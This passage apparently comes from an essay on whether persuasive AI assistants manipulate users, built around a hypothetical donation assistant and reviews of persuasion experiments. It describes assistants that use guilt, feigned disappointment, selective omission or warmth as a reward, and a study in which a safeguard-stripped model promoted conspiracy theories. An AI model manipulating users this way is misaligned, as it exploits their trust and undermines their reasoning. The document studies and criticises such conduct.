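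In a third experiment, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics and $1.43 after reading both. This counts against the usual defence of reply E. If Rokia's story had helped people grasp the statistics, those who read both should have given at least as much as those who read only the story. However, the statistics may have made the problem seem too big for a small donation to matter. Readers of Rokia's letter also learned that their money would go to her and improve her life, while those who read only the statistics learned of no benefit as definite.

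We can't tell from the results whether $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little. Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount, and that the bias is only in caring inconsistently.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) tried to replicate the effect and found no support for it, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. In the first of the original experiments, whether people saw Rokia or the statistics explained about 6 per cent of the variation in donations, after allowing for the lesson. The replication's estimate was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval reaching only 0.3 per cent.

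In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, with 2,003 Americans. Kogut and Ritov had found that people gave more to identified victims only when there was a single victim. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, the new study found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. Earlier studies taken together point to a small average effect at most, so reply E would not necessarily raise more money than reply B.

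Reply E could still be harmful with an average effect near zero. An assistant that had learned which users respond to photographs could send photographs only to those users, who might include Dana.

We can check whether the photograph has distorted her judgment without deciding how much she ought to give. Suppose she could save either one child she has seen in a photograph or, with the same money, two children whom nobody has photographed. If she chooses the one child because of the photograph, she gives that child more weight than her own belief in equality allows, and Ines and Omar could both see the mistake. If she chooses the two children and is also more willing to give than before, the photograph may have helped her understand what the figures mean. Ines and Omar could still disagree about whether the total was too high.

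Small and colleagues suggest that accepting some distortion may be worthwhile, because people might give less overall if charities never showed them individuals. This could be a reason to send reply E even if it manipulates Dana, but it doesn't show that the reply isn't manipulative. The reply may also fail the effectiveness test for transparency. If explaining the effect to Dana would halve her donation, as the lesson did with Rokia's donors, then the photograph's influence on her depended on her not knowing about it.

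### Guilt and the assistant's own feelings

Suppose the assistant adds to reply B, "Imagine explaining to this child's mother what you spent the money on instead." This invites Dana to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if they would prefer to do something seriously immoral. If Dana had promised the $5,500 to a hospital that was relying on it, and wanted an excuse to break her promise, some guilt would be fitting.

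But Dana hasn't promised anything, and she is asking whether she ought to give at all. Guilt is appropriate when someone has done wrong or is about to, and reply B's argument shows only that she has a strong reason to give. If the assistant made her feel guilty about keeping the money, it would be treating her question as settled. Pity is appropriate whenever someone is suffering, so Dana can pity a sick child before she decides what she owes the child. While the question is open, the assistant can appeal to her pity but shouldn't appeal to her guilt.

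The assistant might also tell Dana that it would be disappointed if she kept the money. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example of manipulation in which a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor may at least be sincere, but if the assistant has no feelings, it would be getting Dana to act on a false belief, as in reply F.

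The appeal would be objectionable even if the assistant really were disappointed. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew that, so he isn't informing her of anything. He hopes her sympathy will make her give his preference more weight than it deserves that evening. The assistant's disappointment is even less relevant to whether Dana ought to give, which depends on the children, her own life and the people who rely on her.

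Warmth is harder to assess because the assistant needn't claim to feel anything. A friendly tone may legitimately help Dana think about an uncomfortable question, but warmth can also work as a reward. Noggle repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. In the story, he was soon lecturing from the hallway, although nobody had given him a reason to move.

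An assistant could do the same to Dana by answering warmly whenever she leans towards giving and flatly whenever she mentions her savings. It might learn to do this without anyone planning it if its training rewarded donations. Dana would probably not notice, because each reply would seem polite. She would be especially vulnerable if she thought of the assistant as a friend, because friendship, Noggle argues, depends on both people giving up manipulation.

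Developers can test for this by writing pairs of messages that differ only in what the user has decided. For example, Dana might write that she has thought it over and will give the $5,500, or that she has thought it over and will keep the money. If the assistant calls her decision wonderful when she gives but says only that it understands when she doesn't, it is rewarding her for giving.

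## What experiments show about how AI moral arguments work on people

Whether reply B rationally persuades Dana depends partly on how she responds to it. She might weigh the argument, or she might give because her assistant seems to think she should. Her donation would look the same either way, so researchers need experiments to tell the two apart.

### Weighing reasons or deferring

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies that used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

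In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The stated source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

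In Study 2, 490 people answered a dilemma, talked to a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless during the earlier conversation. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People who got useless answers thought much less of AdviceAI, but its advice on the dilemma affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. Answers moved by 18.5 points on average.

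This might suggest that people were responding to the reasons and ignoring the source. But they might also have accepted the recommendation because that particular piece of advice looked sensible. Landes and colleagues separated these possibilities in Study 3, with 663 people. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, but its justification varied:

- One group read good reasons, such as what the seller could do with an extra $100.
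- One group read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
- One group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than no reasons. Absurd reasons seemed to backfire, moving people about 7 points towards the altruistic option, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution. They conclude that people defer to moral advice that "seems good enough" until they notice something obviously wrong. They also describe a similar experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which used a dilemma about sacrificing someone and also found that adding a justification made no difference.

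Study 3 is the best available evidence that people defer to an AI's moral advice, but it is weaker than it first appears. The recommendation without reasons moved people by 6.9 points, and the recommendation with good reasons moved them by about 9.9, calculated from the averages that Landes and colleagues report. The 3-point gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real, and a study of this size would often fail to detect a real difference that small.

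The good reasons also gave people little new information. Anyone who knows that a laptop will sell for $300 instead of $200 can see the case for taking the higher offer. The neutral restatement mentioned both prices, so people who read it may have weighed the same reason. And since nobody answered twice without reading advice, we can't tell how much of the change came from thinking about the question again.

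These results matter most for the respect view. Terry Price feared that persuasion leads listeners to defer, and Galley answered that a persuader doesn't intend them to. If Landes and colleagues are right, deference is common even when the AI gives reasons, so good intentions wouldn't prevent it. Dana might read all three steps of reply B, find nothing silly in them, and accept the conclusion because the assistant reached it.

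She might not realise she had done so. Participants who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't changed detectably more. So if an assistant asked Dana whether its argument had convinced her, her answer would be little evidence of whether she had weighed it.

### Changes that last for two weeks

Dana is asking how to live, so a shift in her general moral outlook would matter more than a changed answer about a laptop. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which treat some acts as wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being.

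In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, again alone.

The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation. It is useful because someone who approves of harming one person to save five might care a lot about saving lives, or might just not mind causing harm. The method compares two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, the harm does more good than bad, so utilitarian and deontological principles disagree. In the other, the harm isn't worth it on either view. If a person rejects the harm in a share *i* of the dilemmas where the principles disagree, and in a share *c* of those where they agree, then:

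- utilitarian inclination *U* = *c* − *i*
- deontological inclination *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects the harm in 80 per cent of the cases where the principles agree and 50 per cent of those where they disagree has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Someone who rejects it in half of each kind has a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0.5. Both accept the harm equally often when the principles disagree, but only the first rejects pointless harm more often than worthwhile harm.

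Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to people's judgments of social and political policies.

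They take the two-week result as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. The result does make it unlikely that people were just being polite to the chatbot, but a belief adopted by deferring can last as long as one that someone has thought through. Jillian, the student who believes she should go to medical school because her father thinks so, might go on believing it for years. The final test also used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts.

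The experiment is more informative about the view that influence should survive reflection. People with similar starting views ended up with different ones because they were randomly assigned different chatbots, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. If an assistant recorded such a shift as Dana's informed preference, it would partly be recording its own choice of principles. The experiment doesn't show where she would settle if she heard both sides, because no group talked to both chatbots.

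### Philosophical arguments and donations

Reply B is an argument for giving money, and researchers have tested such arguments without any AI. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, ran four experiments with online participants. Participants read philosophical arguments for giving, a story about a child whose life had improved through donations, both, or a control text such as a passage from a school physics book. Moving stories seemed to increase giving. But Schwitzgebel recalls that by 2019 the three had tried several times to write an argument that would increase donations, and had failed.

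Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest with a $1,000 prize, half for the winning author and half for a charity of the author's choice. To win, an argument had to make people donate more of a surprise bonus payment than a control group did, as Schwitzgebel explained in Nautilus. Entries were limited to 500 words of text. The organisers received 90, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists, and chose 20 to test.

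Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote the winning argument. They point out that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and ask readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. All five finalists raised more than the control text, by around 45 per cent on average. The winner's lead over the next best was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

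The contest refutes the idea that argument never moves people to give, but it doesn't show that readers of the winning entry responded to its logic. One reader could see that it would be inconsistent to value their own child's sight so much and a stranger's so little, while another could imagine their own child going blind and give because of how that felt. As with appeals to the Golden Rule, the feeling may help a reader see the reason, so the two can be hard to separate even in principle.

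Schwitzgebel and Cushman also chose the winner in much the same way as the donation assistant chose between replies B and F, by seeing which raised the most money. That is fine in an experiment, and they had asked for philosophical arguments. But the result measures how persuasive an entry was, so an unsound entry could have won. The sums were also small, and giving away part of an unexpected bonus is different from deciding to give up $5,500 a year.

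### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them attempts to change someone's view on a UK policy. People didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the first two experiments, AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8 points, and by nearly 10 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. Professional canvassers moved it by about 7.

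The AI's main advantage seems to have been quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

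Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. On the view that manipulation damages reasoning, only the last is clearly a problem. A capable AI could probably list as many claims against the policy, so someone impressed by the length is making a mistake that Ines and Omar could both recognise. But we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and because the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, we can't be sure that the number of claims made the difference.

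People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This matters for the view that manipulators are indifferent to good reasons. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a developer who rewards persuasion isn't training the assistant to prefer true claims, and listeners won't correct for this by catching its errors.

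The closest experiment to Dana's case is Hackenburg and colleagues' last one. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to an AI that the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

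Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People in the Save the Children experiment gave about as much from a second bonus whether they had talked to an AI, a canvasser or neither. They may have forgotten the facts, which can happen whether an argument is good or bad, so the fading doesn't show that they rejected the arguments on reflection.

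Changes in people's attitudes may not even predict how they will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an AI about a petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. So an assistant could get Dana to donate while barely changing her opinion of global charities, or convince her completely without getting her to donate. In either case, we would still have to ask whether she had weighed the reasons.

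### Whether true arguments have an advantage

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to testing whether sound arguments win because people can tell they are better, as a defender of persuasive AI might hope. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the researchers measured belief before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

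A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard version gave similar results. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the AI was roughly as good at misleading people as at correcting them. People rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. But 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

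The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguing for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations where the AI didn't follow its instructions and often argued against the theory instead. But the AI was also less persuasive when it did follow them.

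Even under the accuracy rule, promoting a theory still raised belief by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the AI did this by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Reply C has the same fault, so a rule against false statements would stop reply F but not reply C.

After a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Dana would probably recover from reply F just as easily if someone told her what a net really achieves, but outside an experiment, no such correction is planned.

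The missing advantage for truth may have something to do with AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, while AI persuaders did not. One explanation is that people find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. If so, AI doesn't have this difficulty, which usually gives listeners some protection against human liars.

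We should be careful about applying these findings to moral arguments, because researchers could check facts to tell true conspiracy theories from false ones, but nobody can check in the same way whether distance matters morally. We can learn a lot from these experiments about the second premise of reply B, which concerns what $5,500 can achieve, but little about the first.

### Facts, recommendations and trust

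Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that an AI's evidence matters a great deal, at least for conspiracy theories, which suggests that people weren't mostly deferring to the AI. In two experiments with 2,193 people who already believed a conspiracy theory, the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. When the AI argued against the theory with evidence, as in the ordinary version, belief fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment. When it still called the theory false and tried to persuade people, but without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

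People who trusted AI more were somewhat easier to persuade, so deference may have played a part. But even people with fairly low trust changed their minds substantially. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The influence therefore seems to pass the effectiveness test for transparency, though the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points.

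These results seem to conflict with Study 3 by Landes and colleagues, where reasons added nothing detectable. The most likely explanation is that only some of the reasons told people something new. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked may never have heard what is wrong with their favourite piece of evidence, but the seller of the laptop already knew that $300 is more than $200. If this explanation is right, Dana might weigh what an assistant tells her about malaria nets, which she knows little about, but defer to it on whether she ought to give, where it has less to teach her. Philosophers who worry about moral deference would prefer that she defer on the facts about nets and weigh the moral reasons herself.

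### Open and hidden persuasion

In the AI experiments described so far, researchers arranged for people to read an AI's arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. They instructed it to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of these participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

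One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, which moved them by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the conversation's effect would have equaled about 21 percentage points and the covert argument's about 1.

Covert persuasion failed mainly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who did receive a covert argument, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People exposed to covert persuasion were also slightly more likely than others to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less keen to keep using it.

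Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. In this study, open influence was far stronger than hidden influence, so making AI persuasion visible may not be enough to protect people. The result doesn't show that hiding an argument weakens it, because the covert arguments were also much shorter. In conversations where the chatbot covertly raised basic income, the sentences that named it typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also tested the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the time their effect was measured.

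Dana is more like the people in the open conversation, because she raised the subject herself and will read a whole reply about it. The reassuring result applies to an assistant that brings up the gift when she asks about recipes, not to one that answers her moral question.

### Arguing back

Open persuasion gives people the chance to object, but they may not take it when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

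Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. Many people described it as having no real opinions, or a position that someone had programmed in, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Research by Zakary Tormala and Lu (summarised in Stanford, 2025) suggests another explanation. People were more open to opposing messages they believed came from AI because they thought it was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A warning about the AI's aims might help people who think it is neutral, but might make those who think it can't be persuaded argue even less.

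Landes and colleagues found no such effect from labelling advice as human or AI, perhaps because participants in Study 1 read only four sentences and had nobody to argue with.

This is the finding that bears most directly on reply B, which invites Dana to object. On the respect view, the invitation is worth something only if a good objection can change the assistant's conclusion. Tomaino's results suggest that Dana also has to *believe* that it can. If she assumes the answer is fixed, she won't mention her brother's rent, and even an open-minded assistant can't take it into account. An assistant could help by naming something that would change its view, such as dependants or debts.

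Friendly language may also discourage objections. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three older language models reply to posts from an online forum where people ask others to change their minds. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the other person, often starting with a phrase like the one in the title. The human comments that had changed someone's mind seldom expressed such trust. Paid readers thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the writer's view in 83 per cent of comparisons. The readers were guessing what would persuade someone else, so we don't know whether the friendliness would have worked.

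None of this shows that people who argue less also reason less. Someone might stop defending a view to think about the other side, as one might hope they would in a good conversation. When to exercise is also a matter of taste, and people may defend their moral convictions harder, even against a machine.

### A study that would separate reasoning from deference

Researchers could learn more by discrediting either the reasons or the adviser after a person has been persuaded. The person's belief should weaken if it rests on the one they discredited.

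Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they agree that someone in Dana's position ought to give, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then gives them an argument like reply B about an invented charity, and agreement rises by 20 points. The researchers next show each person one of three notes, chosen at random:

- The first contains only irrelevant news about the charity, such as its new office.
- The second explains that a coin toss decided which side the AI would argue for.
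- The third contains the same irrelevant news, and also mentions that the charity's costs have risen so much that saving a life now takes 20 times as much money.

The third note doesn't discredit the AI, because its figure was right when it gave it. It also doesn't point out that the new cost matters. Only people who understood why the old cost supported giving are likely to see this for themselves. The results might then look like one of these invented patterns:

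| Note | Rise that remains if people weighed the reasons | Rise that remains if people deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant news | 20 | 20 |
| Coin toss | 17 | 5 |
| Higher costs | 4 | 17 |

Even careful reasoners might be slightly less persuaded after learning about the coin toss. It shows that the AI could have argued for keeping the money, which is a good reason to wonder what it left out. The researchers should therefore ask separately whether the argument gives *a* reason to donate and whether the person *ought* to donate, all things considered. Learning about the coin toss shouldn't change a careful reasoner's answer to the first question, but it might reasonably change the second.

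The study would need three more groups. One would answer twice without talking to an AI, to show how much answers drift. Another would hear the AI argue for keeping the money. The third would read an argument with a plausible flaw, such as one that moves straight from "you have a strong reason to give" to "you must give exactly a tenth". The flaw needs to be plausible because absurd reasons, like those Landes and colleagues used, could show only that people notice nonsense. If a subtly flawed argument persuades as well as a sound one of the same length, people are either deferring or failing to spot the flaw, and the notes would help to show which.

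It would also need a large sample. In Study 3 by Landes and colleagues, the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of about 22 points, judging from the results they report. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, researchers need about 15.7 × 22²/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 3 points, roughly the gap between good reasons and no reasons in that study, they would need about 840 people per group, compared with the 220 or so that Landes and colleagues had.

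Many people would probably fall between the table's two columns, because someone can weigh an argument and also trust whoever offers it. Dana might see why the cost of saving a life matters and still rely on the assistant to have mentioned anything else that matters. To find out how common this is, the researchers could show some people both the coin toss and the higher costs, and see whether the two together remove more of the rise than either does alone.

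## Whether an AI should meet a stricter standard than a person

Even if a study found that most people defer to an AI's moral arguments, developers would still have to decide what an assistant may say to them. People also defer to doctors, parents and friends, and we tolerate some charm and selective emphasis from them. Some philosophers think we are right to, because manipulation isn't a distinct kind of wrong or even a typical one. If they are right, it isn't obvious why we should hold an AI to a stricter standard.

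### Doubts about whether manipulation is wrong

In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) describes an ordinary morning to show how common manipulation is. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your toothpaste contains a whitener that does nothing except suggest cleanliness. You get your daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that she'll prove she is a grown-up if she dresses faster than you. You then send a touchy colleague a slightly exaggerated account of why you are late.

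Cohen also argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it only seems bad because we think of extreme examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of certain features it has, such as exploiting a psychological weakness, lacking transparency, having effects the target doesn't want, or departing from what people expect in the situation. Influence with few of these features is close to ordinary tact.

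The encyclopedia entry replies that people normally use the word "manipulation" to criticise, and that a neutral definition still leaves us to explain why the bad cases are bad. Cohen's own list suggests what is wrong with reply C. The assistant predicts how Dana would react to a true sentence, hides the sentence from her, and gives her less than she would expect from an adviser. So we could agree with Cohen that most manipulation is harmless and still object to this case.

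In her argument about autonomy, Sarah Buss points out that manipulators usually need their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation, since much of it is benign or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by behaving in ways we could fairly call manipulative.

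One response is that autonomy includes the ability to achieve the ends we have chosen, and false beliefs damage that ability even if they leave our values and reasoning intact. Reply F does this to Dana if she wants to know how much good her money can do. Another response is that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept, in courtship for example, isn't the wrongful kind. This seems right, but then whether manipulation is wrongful depends largely on what the person would accept. Two people on a first date both know roughly what the other is doing, whereas Dana hasn't agreed to anything similar with her budgeting assistant.

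Sophie Gibert uses examples to argue that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024), an unpublished reply, describes several of them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to goad him into foolish risks. Each makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anyone.

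Parmer answers that people do dispute the ethics of these tactics in selling, legal advocacy and sport. Even if the tactics are permissible, they may be permissible because of the conventions of competition. Manipulation could then still be wrong by default, meaning that it always needs a special justification, which in basketball those conventions would provide.

Parmer also discusses a case that is harder for Gibert. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue wouldn't want him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert offers no general theory of our rights against interference, and such a theory would somehow have to forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation.

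Molly's remark is true, like everything in reply C, and both philosophers think Tom has a complaint against her. They disagree only about what to call it. An assistant's developers can decide that the assistant shouldn't send reply C without settling that disagreement.

### Whether this tolerance extends to AI

Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. This would explain why the basketball player's taunts seem acceptable, since her opponent expects them and can taunt her back. But a coach who used the same taunts to make his own player lose would be betraying him. Dana's assistant is more like the coach, because she asked it for help. It can still be tactful, for instance by starting with the less uncomfortable considerations. The saleswoman's excuse applies to it only if Dana knows that it is selling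 something.

*Evaluating Manipulation (2025)* argues that manipulation is wrong on welfarist as well as Kantian grounds. Manipulators substitute their own choice for that of the person whose life is at stake, and as outsiders they probably lack important information. This argument needs some adjustment for AI, since an assistant may know far more than Dana about malaria and remember her finances better than she does. But unless she has told it, it doesn't know whether her brother is about to find work or how much she would resent a smaller flat.

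Tarsney starts from the mild deceptions we tolerate in each other, such as a lawyer professing confidence in a client's innocence, or a car manufacturer advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks these habits do limited harm because we have learned to expect them and adjust, and because people are similar enough in intelligence and eloquence that nobody can gain too much from them. For example, it is hard to take someone's life savings using only ordinary marketing.

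Tarsney argues that AI could weaken both protections. A single system can write personal messages to millions of people at once, and future systems may find ways to mislead people without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. Rival persuaders would not necessarily cancel each other out, because a political party could gain an advantage in an election just by getting a new system a few months before its opponents. People may also come to rely on AI without checking it, as Tarsney does with his navigation app, which he trusts so completely that it could easily send him past particular billboards.

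Stricter rules may also be easier to enforce on AI. Tarsney cites Owain Evans and colleagues, who suggest that AI systems could meet higher standards more consistently than people, that a machine's right to lie matters less than a person's, and that monitoring compliance would be cheaper. Developers can put Dana's question to an assistant a thousand times, with small changes, and count how often it mentions that the estimates are rough, whereas nobody can replay Anna's conversation with Bob to see what else she might have said about abortion.

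Scale and enforcement seem to be the best of these reasons, because they don't depend on AI being unusually cunning. The argument from unequal ability may rest partly on how much an AI writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the length and speed of human debaters, it no longer outperformed those who had been coached. If that result holds for moral arguments, keeping replies short unless the user asks for more would be a useful restriction. But a short reply leaves more out, so the assistant would have to choose more carefully what to include.

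### Disclosure and defensive systems

Tarsney's first safeguard is "extreme transparency". Anyone who publishes AI-generated content would have to disclose the model and version that produced it, the prompt they used, and the full unedited output. If a charity had instructed Dana's assistant to leave out anything discouraging, disclosing the prompt would reveal this.

Disclosing an AI's prompt would catch careless or brazen manipulators, but not a donation assistant that learned in training to send whatever argument raised the most money. Its prompt might be only "Answer the user's question helpfully." The disclosure would also need to include what the developers rewarded, and even then few users would read it. It would be more useful to journalists and researchers, who could compare thousands of prompts and outputs.

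Tarsney's second safeguard is a defensive system, a separate AI that detects misleading statements and adds context. In reply C, it could restore the missing sentence. He thinks such systems could help even against a more powerful AI that acted on its own goals, as long as the defensive systems themselves weren't agents.

Reply B's moral premise would be harder for a defensive system to annotate. Ines might want no note at all, while Omar might want one explaining why many people think they owe more to those close to them. If the system added every serious objection, it would attach pages of philosophy to a three-line argument. It could instead add one sentence saying that people dispute the premise, with a link to arguments on both sides. The company that makes the assistant shouldn't be the only one to write these notes, since its assistant and its defensive system might well overlook the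 same things.

Tarsney also considers a simpler defence from Evans and colleagues, which is to build an AI that avoids careless falsehoods and to let users question it. Dana could ask whether she would change her mind after a day of independent research. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because Dana might not think to ask, a capable AI might subtly discourage her from asking, and people who receive a campaign message often can't reply.

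### When one system advises millions

Robin McKenna worries that a few actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments". This could happen even if no one lies and no single argument is objectionable by itself.

Suppose the people in a large group differ in how confident they are that they ought to give a tenth of their income. Their credences average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each conversation with an adviser moves them a fifth of the way towards the view the adviser argues for, so after five conversations each person keeps 0.8⁵, or about a third, of their original distance from that view. If everyone consults the same assistant, the standard deviation falls to about 0.08. If each person has their own adviser for all five conversations, and the advisers' views vary as much as the group's but are unrelated to those of the people they advise, it falls only to about 0.19.

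Each of those steps could come from a sound argument with every caveat included. The narrowing comes from using the same selection for everyone. Tailoring the arguments might even conceal the narrowing. An assistant could start from Dana's belief in equality and from Priya's loyalty to her church and lead both women to the same conclusion, and they would seem to have reached it independently.

Moral agreement can be good, as it is on slavery, which many people once defended. But agreement is much weaker evidence that people are right if they all had the same adviser than if they had different ones.

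Mistakes also become harder to correct when everyone relies on the same assistant. Suppose any adviser has a one in ten chance of overlooking an important objection. With thousands of independent advisers, about a tenth of people won't hear the objection at first, but they can learn it from the rest. If everyone uses one assistant, there is a one in ten chance that nobody hears it. The average number of uninformed people is the same in both cases, but with one assistant there may be no one to notice the mistake.

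Sending everyone reply A wouldn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to choose the "main considerations". Varying which considerations the assistant mentions and in what order would help, as would directing people to writers who disagree with each other. Having several companies build assistants would also help, though less than it seems if they all train on similar text.

### What strict limits would cost

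If an assistant said less to avoid influencing millions of people, some of them would be worse off, and other people might be too. Suppose a million users ask Dana's question, and one in a hundred of them would give $5,500 a year and endorse the gift on reflection, but only if somebody showed them the argument. If the assistant says nothing, malaria charities receive $55 million less a year. By GiveWell's figure for nets, that money would have saved about 10,000 lives a year, provided that the charities could use it all.

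An assistant also influences people when it stays silent. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". If an assistant draws up Dana's budget with no line for charity, it makes keeping the money the easy choice, just as setting aside a tenth for donations by default would make giving the easy choice.

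Strict rules have a further drawback if they bind only the most careful companies. Dana could turn to a charity's fundraiser, a video or a less scrupulous chatbot and hear a worse version of the argument her assistant wouldn't give her.

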